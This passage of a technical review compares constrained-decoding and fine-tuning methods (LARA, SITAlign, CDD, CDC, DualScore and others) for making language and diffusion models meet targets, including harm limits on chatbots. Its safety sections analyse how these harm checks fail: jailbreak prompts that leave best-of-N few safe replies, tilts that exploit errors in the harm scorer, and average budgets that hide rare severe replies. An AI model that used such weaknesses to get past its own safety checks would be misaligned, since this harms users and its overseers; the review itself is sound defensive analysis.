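No other group appears to have repeated the SPDD experiments. Su and Zhang (2026), in *Constraints Are Graphs, Not Chains*, cite SPDD among methods that give up an exact guarantee to handle a broader range of constraints, but they don't run it. Direct comparisons are rare in this field, partly because researchers evaluate soft guidance and hard constraints with different metrics, as the survey *Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) notes.

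A comparison with the decoder in *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (Dang and Ermon, 2026) would be particularly informative. That decoder guarantees that its output obeys any rule a finite automaton can check. At each step, it draws a complete sequence from the model's current predictions, restricted to sequences that obey the rule, and keeps some of the tokens. On 200 function-calling tasks with Dream-7B, it raised accuracy from 67.5% to 79.2% and took 4% longer than unconstrained sampling.

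Su and Zhang point out that running totals need only small automata. A rule requiring at least ten ocean words needs 11 states, one for each count from zero to nine and one for ten or more, whereas the function-calling automata have about 1,000. The decoder of Dang and Ermon should therefore be able to guarantee ten ocean words in *every* story with little extra computation, compared with SPDD's pass rate of 92.1%. In effect, it would recalculate the strength of the bias at each step from the number of ocean words still needed and the number of positions left. SPDD's update uses neither number. The decoder would still treat the masked positions as independent at each step, so, like SPDD, it would lack the future-value term.

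## Can it hold a language model to a safety limit?

A table of token contributions is enough for the ocean target, but not for a limit on the average harm of a chatbot's replies. The same words can appear in a chemistry lesson and in instructions for making a poison, so the harm score has to come from a network that reads the whole reply. Operators also want replies to be helpful, which adds a second score. Write h(x) for the helpfulness score of a reply x, c(x) for its harm score and τ for the harm budget. The problem is then

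maximise average of h(x) − β · KL(r ‖ p)

subject to average of c(x) ≤ τ

The averages are over both prompts and replies, and β is the gain in helpfulness needed to justify one nat of divergence from the base model.

This formulation comes from training. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, asked annotators to rank pairs of replies for helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and to label a reply safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. They trained one network to predict each kind of judgment. Training then alternated between changing the language model's weights to raise h − λc and changing λ according to the average harm. Three rounds of this cut the share of harmful replies on their test prompts from 53.08% to 2.45%. (From the second round they also added prompts from people attacking the model, so the multiplier doesn't deserve all the credit.)

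Dai and colleagues first wrote the limit as a rule for every reply, c(x) ≤ 0. They relaxed it to a limit on the average because their training method, reinforcement learning, can't easily guarantee anything about all possible replies. The sampling methods use the same average limit, carried over from this work.

### LARA: the same multiplier without training

LARA, the method of Chittepu and colleagues, leaves the weights alone and moves the multiplier into the sampler. Charging λ for each unit of harm above the budget turns the objective into the average of h(x) − λ · c(x), minus β times the divergence, plus the constant λτ. The best distribution for each prompt is again an exponential tilt:

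r(x) = p(x) · exp( (h(x) − λ · c(x)) / β ) / Z(λ)

The combination h − λc is the augmented reward. Substituting the tilt back in leaves a dual function of one variable:

D(λ) = β · average over prompts of log Z(λ) + λτ

The original problem is a maximisation, so the right λ minimises D. A binary search finds this λ by reweighting one batch of scored base-model replies until the average harm meets the budget, much as Khalifa and colleagues reweighted their samples. Chittepu and colleagues used 2,000 prompts with 20 replies each. To choose λ cautiously, they then repeated the search on 10,000 random resamples of the calibration data and kept the 97.5th percentile of the resulting multipliers. The repeated searches took about two minutes in total.

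The closed-form dual is older than LARA. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) used it in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* to compute λ from 1,000 prompts with 128 replies each, then fine-tuned the model once on the augmented reward. They did this for eight safety margins, and the measured safety gains were close to the predicted ones. LARA omits the fine-tuning and adds a finite-sample guarantee for λ.

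With M prompts and K replies per prompt, the guarantee puts the calibrated λ within ε/μ of the best one with probability at least 1 − δ. Here μ is the smallest curvature of the dual function on the search interval, and

ε = 2C · √( 2 · log(2(M + 1)/δ) / M ) + C²Λ/(βM) + B

C is the largest possible size of a harm score, Λ is the top of the search interval, and B is the error from having only K replies per prompt. The proof also implies that the average harm under the exact tilt lies within ε of the budget, which is closer to what an operator wants to know.

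The first two terms are reasonable, at about 0.21 for 2,000 prompts when C, Λ and β all equal 1 and δ = 5%. But B contains the square of exp(2(H + ΛC)/β), where H is the largest absolute value of a helpfulness score. If H is also 1 and each prompt gets 20 replies, B is about 345, even though the harm score only ranges from −1 to 1. Reducing B to 0.1 would take about 240 million replies per prompt. The theorem establishes that calibration improves with more data, but its bound is too loose to certify that a real deployment meets the safety limit.

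### Does best-of-N sample from the tilt?

Chittepu and colleagues apply the augmented reward in two ways. Token-level decoders use it to adjust next-token probabilities. These decoders omit or approximate the future-value term, so they call λ a heuristic there. For whole replies they use best-of-N, which draws N replies from the base model and returns the one with the highest h − λc. They say λ then corresponds directly to the solution of the constrained problem, but this claim is too strong because best-of-N doesn't sample from the tilted distribution.

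If no two replies have the same score, best-of-N multiplies the base probability of a reply by N · F^(N−1), where F is the share of base replies to that prompt with lower scores. The tilt multiplies it by an exponential of the score itself. Best-of-N therefore does not depend on β, and it can't make any reply more than N times as likely as it is under the base model. For every prompt, its KL divergence from the base model is log N − (N − 1)/N, or 2.05 nats for N = 20.

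The tilt is more sensitive than best-of-20 to how much the replies to a prompt vary in augmented reward. Suppose the augmented rewards of base replies are normally distributed with standard deviation s. The tilt raises their average by s²/β, while best-of-20 raises it by about 1.87s, so the two agree when s = 1.87β. If s is half as large, because the replies differ little in quality or harm, the tilt raises the average by a quarter as much and best-of-20 by half as much. Increasing N doesn't close the gap, because best-of-N then concentrates on the highest scores. Choosing among the N replies at random, with probabilities proportional to exp((h − λc)/β), would approach the tilt as N grows.

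The calibration may still suit best-of-20 quite well. Each calibration prompt has 20 replies, and the estimated tilt can only reweight those 20. When β is small, nearly all the weight falls on the top reply, so the search in effect measures the harm of best-of-20. This would also explain why Chittepu and colleagues advise an N at least as large as the number of replies per calibration prompt.

They report the following results for Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model, with best-of-20.

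| Harm budget | Calibrated λ | Average harm score |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | no solution | |

The sampler meets every budget down to −4.50, usually with about 0.13 to spare, possibly because of the cautious percentile. The failure at −5.00 is at least partly due to the sampler, though Chittepu and colleagues attribute it to the base model. At λ = 17 the sampler already chooses almost purely for low harm, and the least harmful of 20 replies averages only a little below −4.5. Drawing more replies would let it meet lower budgets.

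### How LARA compares with fine-tuning

The main comparison used 1,024 test prompts from BeaverTails, a dataset of questions and answers with harm labels, and separate scoring networks from the Safe RLHF project. Best-of-20 with the calibrated λ gave the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness among the methods that leave the weights unchanged. It was more helpful than SafeDPO, a form of safety fine-tuning that takes less compute, and about as harmless. Safe RLHF did better than all of these methods. With λ = 0 the replies were highly harmful, and raising λ from 0.6 to 2.0 made them less helpful but only a little safer.

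The three token-level versions (ARGS, PARGS and CD-Q) did worse. They reduced harm but were less helpful than the model they started from, as measured by the same scoring networks.

The multiplier looks less effective when a second judge, GPT-4o-mini, rates the same replies from 1 to 10. Its ratings of best-of-20 barely changed between λ = 0, the calibrated value and the larger one. Chittepu and colleagues argue that GPT misses the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness because its ratings of the two have a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the scoring networks. That is plausible but incomplete, because the same judge rated CD-Q's replies as more harmless when λ rose. Best-of-20's replies may have changed too little, or they may have improved their harm scores without becoming much safer.

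Chittepu and colleagues set τ, the limit on average harm, to −4 for Llama and 0.8 for Qwen2.5-3B, because the Qwen model started from a higher average harm. They describe training the harm scorer on pairwise rankings, which fixes only the differences between scores for replies to the same prompt. Adding 5 to every score for one prompt would fit the rankings equally well, so a limit of −4 has no meaning outside the scorer that produced the scores. Dai and colleagues avoid this problem by also training on safe and unsafe labels, which places the boundary between the two at zero. Huang and colleagues avoid it by requiring an improvement over the base model, so that any constant added to a prompt's scores cancels.

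### SITAlign: a constraint at every token

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) proposes SITAlign, which imposes the limit at each token instead of once for the whole service. The name comes from "satisficing", the economist Herbert Simon's term for accepting whatever is good enough on some criteria. Before each token, the sampler takes ten candidates, completes the reply from each one with an already trained model, and scores the results to estimate the final reply's helpfulness and harmlessness. It then tilts the candidates' probabilities to maximise expected helpfulness, minus a KL penalty, while keeping expected harmlessness above a threshold.

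In principle this is much stricter than LARA's budget, because a harmless answer to one prompt can't offset a harmful answer to another. It also requires a new λ at every token. To avoid searching for each λ, the sampler approximates the dual function with a quadratic around λ = 0 and finds the quadratic's minimum with a formula.

That formula appears to contain an error. With β = 1 and the helpfulness term left aside, a correct quadratic approximation gives

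λ = (threshold − mean harmlessness) / variance of harmlessness

which is one step of Newton's method. The paper's derivation drops a logarithm, and its formula divides by the mean *square* of the score instead of the variance. Suppose the candidates average −13 with a standard deviation of 2, and the threshold is −12. The correct step is 0.25. The printed formula gives 1/173, or 0.006, which would close about 2% of the gap. The printed multiplier would also change if someone added a constant to every score and to the threshold, although this alters nothing about which replies are safer.

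The two theorems don't establish how much this matters. One bounds the loss from SITAlign's estimates of future reward, assuming λ is exactly right. The other covers the error in λ, but it uses only the fact that the approximate and true values can't differ by more than the largest possible λ, so it would also hold for a sampler that always set λ to zero. Both theorems bound a combined objective, so neither bounds the harm separately.

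The threshold of −12 came from a separate test. The researchers generated 20 replies to each of a set of test prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, another safety dataset, and sorted them into six bins by harmlessness score, from −36 to 0. GPT-4 judged over 90% of the replies scoring −12 or higher to be harmless. In the main experiment, −12 also corresponded to a 50% win-tie rate on harmlessness, meaning GPT-4 rated SITAlign's reply at least as harmless as the baseline model's half the time. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* treats that rate as meeting the constraint.

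At that setting, SITAlign's win-tie rate for helpfulness was 22.3% higher than that of MOD, which maximises a weighted sum of the two scores. But MOD was more harmless, and a weighted sum tuned to the same 50% win-tie rate for harmlessness might have been just as helpful. That rate is also a weak safety standard, since the other half of the replies were less harmless than the baseline's.

### What an average permits

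Suppose 95% of replies have a harm score of −5 and 5% have a score of +15. The average is −4, which meets a budget of −4. A service that sends a million replies a day could send 50,000 severely harmful ones and stay within that budget.

For a single prompt, the tilt makes this outcome less likely. If λ/β is 0.6, a reply scoring −5 gains a factor of exp(12), about 160,000, over one scoring +15. The danger is a prompt to which nearly every base reply is harmful, such as a successful jailbreak (a prompt written to defeat a model's safety training), because best-of-20 then has very few harmless replies to choose from. All twenty replies will be harmful about once in a million attempts if half the base replies are harmful, but 82% of the time if 99% are. Under a shared budget, thousands of harmless answers about recipes can then offset these failures.

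One option is to constrain the whole distribution of harm. In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) train a model so that its harm scores improve on the starting model's at each quantile. They compare the two models' median replies, their worst 1% of replies, and so on. Their method, RAD, can give extra weight to the worst replies, for example by using conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average harm among a chosen share of the worst cases.

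The scorer used in training rated 97% of the CVaR version's replies as safe, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF and 55% for the starting model. Weighting all quantiles equally gave 92%, so the benefit seems to come from emphasizing the tail. On HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training, GPT-4o-mini rated a tail-weighted version better than Safe RLHF in 28% of cases, worse in 20% and tied in the rest.

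RAD's constraint can also be met while the worst replies become more harmful, because it adds up the improvements across quantiles and ignores any quantile where the new model is worse. If the required improvement is 10, lowering the harm of the best 90% of replies by 12 is enough, however harmful the worst 10% become. Chittepu and colleagues state that the guarantee on tail risk requires these increases in harm to vanish, and report that the increases usually shrink as training proceeds.

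A simpler sampler penalizes replies for harm above the limit but doesn't reward them for falling below it. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) does this with a fixed penalty when selecting from N replies, so a very harmless reply can't make up for a harmful one. With N = 10, over 90% of replies were safe, compared with 60% for Safe RLHF. The base model in this test had already gone through the paper's own safety training, so selection explains only part of the difference.

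### Errors in the harm score

All of these methods rely on a learned scorer, and a tilt favours replies whose harm the scorer underestimates. Suppose true harm has a standard deviation of 2 across base replies, the scorer adds an independent, zero-mean error with a standard deviation of 1, and both are normally distributed. A tilt with λ/β = 0.5 lowers the average measured harm by 0.5 · (4 + 1) = 2.5, but lowers the average true harm by only 0.5 · 4 = 2. If the measured average just meets the budget, the true average exceeds it by 0.5. This excess grows with the multiplier, so it is largest for the strictest budgets.

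Errors of this kind are substantial in practice. The Safe RLHF scorer used to evaluate LARA agrees with annotators on which of two replies is more harmful 70% of the time, and correctly classifies 86% of replies as safe or unsafe. The annotators agreed with one another on only 67% of safety comparisons. A scorer with this accuracy can detect a large fall in harm, but can't certify that fewer than one reply in a thousand is harmful.

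Huang and colleagues prove that a small error in the harm scorer causes a proportionally small violation of the limit. But they measure the error on replies from the base model, and the tilt shifts sampling toward replies where errors may be larger. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* also notes that when the scorers are imperfect, drawing more replies to select from need not lead to the best one.

A scoring error matters even if it is the same for every reply, because it changes when the multiplier stops rising. *Safety as a Budget* (2026) studies this in the training of models that read images and text. If the scorer understates harm, λ can fall to zero while the true average is over the limit, and if it overstates harm, λ keeps rising after the limit is met. The paper proposes labeling a few hundred replies and using them to correct the scorer's scale. This correction and a second fix to the training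 algorithm together reduced harm on unseen prompts from 8.9% to 4.8%. The same correction would be easy to apply before LARA's binary search.

### Limits that hold for each prompt

A multiplier calibrated on one mix of prompts may fail on another. Suppose 5% of the calibration prompts are attacks, with an average harm of +5 after tilting, and the rest average −4.5. The overall average is just below −4. If attacks rise to 20% of real traffic, the same λ gives an average of −2.6. Chittepu and colleagues suggest that LARA's resampled percentile protects against such a mismatch, but resampling can't account for kinds of prompts missing from the calibration set. HC-RLHF, a training method from some of the same researchers, requires the limit on expected harm to hold with high confidence, which guards against an unlucky sample but still constrains an average.

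*Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) takes the more direct approach of making the guarantee apply to every prompt, and replaces the tilt with a cutoff. For each candidate token, a small network estimates the probability that the finished reply will be safe if the base model continues from there. The sampler rejects tokens whose estimates fall below a threshold and keeps the relative odds of the rest. If the estimates are exact and some token always passes, the replies to every prompt are at least as safe as the base model's, and the probability of a safe reply never drops below the threshold.

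The cutoff also limits unnecessary changes. For a prompt that the base model answers safely 90% of the time, a cutoff of 0.5 changes at most 11% of the replies that would have been safe anyway. When the estimates are imperfect, Einbinder and colleagues choose the cutoff using a held-out set of safe replies, which restores a guarantee on this rate of false alarms but not the guarantee on safety.

They argue that a cutoff is more robust than a tilt to errors in the estimates, since an error matters only if it moves a token across the threshold. An error of 0.1 can shift a tilt with λ = 10 by up to 46 percentage points in total variation distance. When they added random noise to the estimates, the cutoff produced more harmless replies than a tilt in 14 of 15 settings. But without noise it was also ahead on all three datasets, by up to 14 percentage points. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the strongest noise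 lowered the cutoff's share of harmless replies from 93.5% to 87.5%, while the tilt's share stayed at 79.5%. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the cutoff performs well overall than that it is robust to errors. The same language model supplied the training labels and judged the results, so mistakes common to the labels and judgments would go unnoticed.

*Anchored Decoding* (2026) sets a different kind of limit, meant to reduce the reproduction of copyrighted text. It caps the KL divergence of the whole reply from a trusted safe model and carries any unused allowance forward to later tokens, much as SPDD carries its slack. The cap holds for each prompt and needs no harm scorer during sampling. But KL divergence is also an average, and capping it limits rare events only loosely. With a cap of one nat, a passage that the safe model would produce once in a million replies could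 still appear in 9.5% of the replies sampled under the cap.

The cutoff's guarantee is also hardest to achieve under attack. In theory, the sampler can switch to a refusal even when the base model gives the refusal's opening words a tiny probability. In practice, it draws a fixed number of candidate tokens and, if they all fail, takes the one with the highest estimated safety. If acceptable tokens have a combined probability of 1%, twenty draws miss them 82% of the time, the same failure rate as best-of-20.

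## When is inner-loop correction or retraining the better choice?

A logit bias adds almost no computation to sampling, but it requires the constrained property to be a sum over tokens, and it leaves out the future-value term, which measures how a token affects what comes later. More computation can ease both limits. The sampler can run a small optimisation at every step, a separate network can learn a correction to the base model, or further training can change the base model's weights.

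### CDD: an optimisation at every step

CDD, one of the baselines in Tomasi and colleagues' experiments, runs an optimisation inside each denoising step. Cardei, Christopher and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Discrete Diffusion*, a retitled version of the paper that introduced the method, set a limit τ on a score g of the whole sequence, such as a toxicity classifier's output. Write p′ for the network's token probabilities at the current step and y for the corrected ones. CDD looks for the y that solves

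minimise KL(p′ ‖ y)

subject to g(most likely tokens under y) ≤ τ

CDD has a different target from the KL projection because its divergence takes the arguments in the opposite order and covers only the current step's predictions.

Suppose the network gives *garden* 71%, *house* 26% and *whale* 3.5% at some position, and the constraint requires *whale*. The closest y gives *garden* and *whale* about 37% each and leaves *house* at 26%. That is enough if the decoder always picks the top token, as Cardei and colleagues assume. A sampler that draws at random from y would still miss *whale* 63% of the time. If Tomasi and colleagues drew CDD's tokens at random, this could partly explain why CDD so often missed the ocean target.

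Picking the top token has no useful gradient, so the optimiser can't tell which probabilities to change. CDD replaces the choice with a Gumbel-softmax relaxation:

φ(v) = exp( (log y(v) + ξ(v)) / T ) / Σᵤ exp( (log y(u) + ξ(u)) / T )

Here ξ(v) is random noise for token v, and T is a temperature. The result is a soft token, a weighted mixture of tokens that the classifier takes as input in place of a single token. Lowering T brings the mixture closer to one token. Without the noise, *garden* stays at 71% when T = 1 and rises to 88% when T = 0.5. The gradient of the classifier's output shows how the toxicity score would change if each token had a little more weight.

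Write Δ(y) for the amount by which the score exceeds τ, or zero if it doesn't. The optimiser takes gradient steps on an augmented Lagrangian:

KL(p′ ‖ y) + λ · Δ(y) + (μ/2) · Δ(y)²

After a few steps it adds μ · Δ to λ, multiplies μ by a fixed factor up to a cap, and repeats until the decoded text meets the limit. (The printed algorithm has the stopping test reversed.) The quadratic term alone would leave a small violation because its gradient fades as Δ shrinks, but λ accumulates past violations, so the gradient of the multiplier term remains.

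CDD can handle many properties that a table of token contributions can't express, because its score can come from any network that reads the whole sequence and supplies gradients. Changing the limit τ takes effect at the next request, although a new property may need a new classifier. CDD applies the limit to each output, so one sequence can't compensate for another.

### Zero violations, and what they cost

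Cardei and colleagues gave toxic prompts to a masked diffusion model with 110 million weights. Without CDD, 32.1% of its 1,000 continuations exceeded a toxicity limit of 0.25; with CDD, none did. Median perplexity rose from 39.8 to 45.4, and an AI judge rated both versions at about 20 out of 100 for fluency and coherence, so the text was poor even without CDD. The loop also appears to optimise against the same classifier that defines the limit, so the absence of violations is good evidence that the loop converges, but weaker evidence that readers would find the text harmless.

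Generation time varied widely. In a separate test with longer texts, the median output took 9.7 seconds, compared with 4.5 for the base model, but the mean was 401 seconds, compared with 4.6. Three-quarters of the outputs finished within 12 seconds, so the slowest quarter must have averaged about 26 minutes. The base model could write 87 texts in 401 seconds, and about two-thirds of its texts pass anyway. I expect rejection sampling, which Cardei and colleagues don't test, to be much faster here, except on prompts where the base model nearly always fails.

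Larger gradient steps shorten the search but make the text less fluent. In a test on 200 samples, raising the step size from 0.2 to 0.8 cut the mean time from 259 to 96 seconds and raised mean perplexity from 54 to 75.

The molecule results are more convincing because Cardei and colleagues checked them with a separate program. Inside the loop they used a network trained to imitate a standard score for how hard a molecule is to make, and they then checked the molecules with the original score. At the strictest limit, 89.4% of the base model's valid molecules failed and none of CDD's did, but CDD produced only 353 valid molecules, compared with the base model's 895. At a looser limit CDD produced 936 valid molecules, again with no violations.

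Other tasks in the paper use hand-built corrections instead of the augmented Lagrangian. To make every molecule new, a search finds the smallest change to the tokens that produces a string outside the database. This gave 511 valid new molecules, compared with 345 for the best unguided baseline. When the task is to count the letters in a word, an outside program counts them and makes the right number the most likely token. When a sentence needs a given word in a given place, the code finds that place and raises the word's probability, which amounts to a logit bias at one position. The zero violations on these last two tasks are therefore weak evidence of how well the optimisation works.

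The convergence theorem doesn't settle the matter either. Its proof uses the gradient of a squared Euclidean distance, although the distance in the theorem is a KL divergence.

### Correcting programs while the model writes them

Whether a program passes its tests depends on the program as a whole and is far from a sum over tokens. *Constrained Code Generation with Diffusion Language Models* (Shao, Cardei and colleagues, 2026) extends the inner-loop approach to this case. Its method, CDC, evaluates the model's current prediction of the whole program, finds the tokens responsible for the problem and corrects only those. It can also mask tokens again, so early mistakes can still be fixed.

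The correction minimises KL(y ‖ p′) plus a penalty for violations. The divergence has its arguments in the same order as in the KL projection, but it still covers only one step. If c(v) is the rate at which the penalty rises with the probability of token v, a linear approximation to the penalty gives

y(v) ∝ p′(v) · exp(−λ · c(v))

This is also a logit bias, but unlike in SPDD, c comes from evaluating the whole draft and changes as the draft changes.

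For functional correctness, Shao and colleagues trained a network to predict whether a program will pass its tests. Using it with Dream-Coder 7B, a diffusion model for code, raised the share of C++ tasks solved by a single program from 34.1% to 65.2% on one benchmark and from 27.7% to 59.2% on another. Training took 1.8 GPU-hours and used problems from outside both benchmarks. On the second benchmark, a decoder that enforced only C++ grammar lowered the share from 27.7% to 25.7%, so syntax errors weren't the main obstacle.

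CDC took 1.7 to 2.0 times as long on average and needed 53% to 61% more peak memory. This is worthwhile for Dream-Coder, because CDC solves more tasks on the first benchmark with one program than ordinary sampling does with ten. Ten ordinary draws would solve 55.5% of the tasks even if someone always picked a correct program when one existed. For Dream 7B, a general text model, CDC solves 20.7% with one program, while ten ordinary draws solve 51.8%. Repeated sampling is the better choice there if tests are available to pick a correct program, though it takes ten runs.

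The predictor has to be good. When Shao and colleagues used a version of the network that lacked its special training, results were 8.5 and 5.3 points below those of the uncorrected model.

For security, a conventional program analyser replaces the predictor. It flags vulnerable code, and the sampler masks the flagged tokens, inserts masks where code is missing and adds the analyser's advice to the prompt. On one benchmark, this raised the share of programs that were both working and secure from 12.0% to 34.3% and took about 2% more time. CDC changed a median of 12 tokens per correction. An autoregressive model asked to rewrite its insecure programs changed a median of 113, but succeeded more often, at 39.8%. The autoregressive model was also a stronger base model.

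### A learned correction with the base model frozen

The optimisation can also happen before sampling. *Score Correction for Generative Models with Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) introduces DualScore, which keeps a pretrained diffusion model unchanged and trains a second network to correct it. The method applies to continuous outputs such as images, where "score" means the gradient of the log-density, the direction in which an image becomes more probable.

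DualScore constrains the whole distribution of an attribute, including attributes that are uncertain. Suppose a classifier gives image x the label a with probability K(a | x), and the target fixes the share of every label. Minimising KL(r ‖ p) under these constraints gives

r(x) ∝ p(x) · exp( Σₐ λ(a) · K(a | x) )

Each label has its own multiplier. For a continuous attribute, such as estimated age, λ becomes a function, which DualScore represents with a neural network. Taking logs turns the product into a sum, so the sampler adds a correction to the base model's score.

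The classifier's uncertainty matters more than one might expect. Suppose 20% of a model's images show women, the classifier is right 90% of the time, and the target is for half the images to get the label "woman". Drawing a label from the target and then one of the base model's images with that label misses the target, because many of the images labelled "woman" are mistakes. Only 36% of the resulting images show women, and a fresh run of the classifier labels only 39% of them "woman". The tilt allows for the errors by raising the odds of images of women fourfold, which takes a multiplier of 1.73, compared with 1.39 for a perfect classifier.

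DualScore is meant to produce the same KL projection as the tilt, but it adds a learned correction at each sampling step. The network has to learn this correction again for each new target, because the target changes the function λ. The tests include class-level fairness in pretrained image models.

Liang, Naderiparizi and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Constrained Generation by Bridging Pretrained Generative Models*, also freeze the base model, but their constraints are hard rules. They train a small module that feeds the gradient of a constraint loss into a model of traffic scenes, so that generated cars stay on the road and don't collide. This is useful when a rule has complicated geometry, but it doesn't control an average.

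### Training the multiplier into the weights

A fine-tuned language model can learn the future-value term. If training succeeds, the model's probability for *boat* reflects the ocean words likely to follow, and sampling takes no more compute than before.

Khalifa and colleagues aim at the KL projection itself. After estimating λ, they draw texts from a proposal model q and update the weights θ of a new model π:

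θ ← θ + α · ( p(x) · exp(λ · b(x)) / q(x) ) · ∇ log π(x)

Here α is the learning rate. Each update makes the sampled text more likely, in proportion to its weight in the brackets. On average, this reduces KL(r ‖ π), the divergence of the exact tilt from the trained model.

The base model serves as the first proposal, but sampling from it is inefficient. In the biography experiment, raising the share of women from 7.4% to 50% gives each biography of a woman 12.5 times the weight of each other biography. By the usual effective-sample-size formula, 1,000 texts from the base model are equivalent to only about 270 equally weighted ones. Khalifa and colleagues therefore replace the proposal with the partly trained model whenever that model is closer to the tilt. Once 40% of the proposal's biographies are about women, 1,000 texts are equivalent to about 960. Each new target still needs another training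 run.

### Relax and reward losses

Smith and colleagues offer two more ways to approximate the same projection. For one, the reward loss, they first estimate λ from base-model samples, as Khalifa and colleagues do, then minimise KL(π ‖ r), with the trained model π as the first argument. This is ordinary reward training with λ · b as the reward.

The relax loss avoids estimating λ. It minimises

(average of b under π − R)² + κ · KL(π ‖ p)

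where κ sets the weight on staying close to the base model. A batch from a perfectly calibrated model will still miss the target slightly by chance, so Smith and colleagues subtract the expected size of that error.

If the model can represent any distribution, minimizing the relax loss also gives an exponential tilt. Setting the loss's derivative to zero gives a multiplier of 2/κ times the remaining shortfall. The shortfall can't reach zero, because the multiplier, and so the tilt, would then be zero too. If a property starts at 20% and the target is 50%, it reaches about 44% with κ = 0.1 and about 49% with κ = 0.01. A smaller κ gets closer to the target but can pull the trained model farther from the base.

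The better choice between the two losses often depends on the number of constraints. The reward loss requires that its samples can be reweighted to meet every target at once. In simulations with 100,000 samples, this was usually impossible with more than 30 constraints, while the relax loss removed most of the error with up to 1,000.

Smith and colleagues saw the same problem with protein models. They set 99 targets to give generated structures a more natural mix of helices and strands. For Genie2, a small diffusion model, the relax loss brought the mix nearly five times closer to that of natural proteins. The reward loss could handle only 15 of the targets and improved the mix twofold. Adding sampling noise also made structures more varied, but 74% of the designs then failed, compared with 14% after fine-tuning.

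On a model of animal faces, the relax loss cut the total variation distance between the species shares and an equal split across six species from 0.306 to 0.101. However, about 8% of the images then showed animals outside the intended class, and some blended two species. The reward loss barely changed the shares.

The largest test used Gemma-2-9B-IT, a language model with nine billion weights. In its children's stories about lawyers, the lawyer was a woman 18% of the time. Smith and colleagues trained one small set of added weights to balance men and women across several professions. Training with the relax loss left less than a third as much imbalance as Khalifa and colleagues' method, but moved the model farther from the base model. The reward loss did slightly better than Khalifa and colleagues' method at the same distance from the base model. Of six professions left out of training, four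 became more balanced and two became less balanced, which is a reason to check a trained model on prompts outside its training set.

Each experiment ran on a single H100 GPU. The relax loss takes more compute, because finding a good κ means fine-tuning the model once for each value tried.

### Dual training of diffusion models

The multiplier can also be updated during training. In *Composition and Alignment of Diffusion Models using Constrained Learning*, Khalafi, Hounie and colleagues (2025) minimise the KL divergence from a pretrained image model while requiring each average reward to reach a minimum. The solution is again the exponential tilt. In practice they measure the divergence over the whole denoising run, because they can't compute it for finished images during this kind of training. Users specify the minimum average rewards they need instead of guessing how heavily to weight each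 reward.

An earlier method has a different target. Khalafi, Ding and Ribeiro (2024), in *Constrained Diffusion Models via Dual Training*, start from datasets instead of rewards. The model has to fit its main dataset as well as possible while also fitting, say, a dataset of an under-represented group to a required standard. Both divergences put the data first, and the best model is a mixture:

(q + λ₁ · q₁ + … + λₘ · qₘ) / (1 + λ₁ + … + λₘ)

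Here q is the main data distribution and q₁ to qₘ are the others. If the group makes up 10% of the main dataset, λ₁ = 0.8 raises it to 50%. The multiplier determines how to mix the training data, which is convenient for someone who has good examples of a property but no way to score it.

Dual training has to alternate between updating the multiplier and training the network. In Hadou and colleagues' radio experiments, it took more than ten times as many outer training iterations to match PDI, their sampling-time method. It also performed worse than PDI when the required data rates changed, because its multiplier was already fixed.

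### Choosing between them

Whether training is worthwhile depends largely on the number of outputs per target. Suppose fine-tuning takes ten GPU-hours and an unconstrained output takes five GPU-seconds. SPDD adds about 3%, or 0.15 seconds, per output, so training saves time only after 240,000 outputs. Tomasi and colleagues measured a sevenfold sampling time for CDD, which adds about 31 seconds per output, so training saves time after about 1,150. If the target changes every day, training saves time only if the service produces that many outputs every day.

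Speed is rarely a good reason to retrain for an additive property. A better reason is that the token-level bias distorts the text and a trained model might not. For a property of the whole output, the first thing to check is how often the base model already complies. If it complies often enough, rejection sampling is practical and needs no training or gradients.

| Constraint | Few outputs, or targets that change often | Many outputs with a stable target |
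|---|---|---|
| Average of a sum over tokens | Fixed logit bias, calibrated on the sampler's own outputs | Fixed bias, or fine-tuning if the bias harms quality |
| Minimum count in each output | SPDD, or an automaton-based decoder if every output must comply | The same |
| Limit on a whole-output score, which the base model often meets | Rejection sampling | Rejection sampling, or training for a required pass rate |
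| Limit on a whole-output score, which the base model rarely meets | CDD, if the score has gradients | Training for a required pass rate |
| Working or secure code | CDC, or repeated sampling if tests are available | CDC, since one predictor serves many tasks |
| Average of a whole-output score, or shares of a few classes | Reweighting a batch of finished outputs | Reward loss, then relax loss if the error is too large |
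| Shares of an uncertain attribute in images | DualScore, if each target lasts long enough to train for | DualScore |
| Dozens or hundreds of averages at once | Relax loss, with retraining for each new set | Relax loss |
| Examples of the property but no score | Dual training, with retraining for each new target | Dual training on a mixture of datasets |
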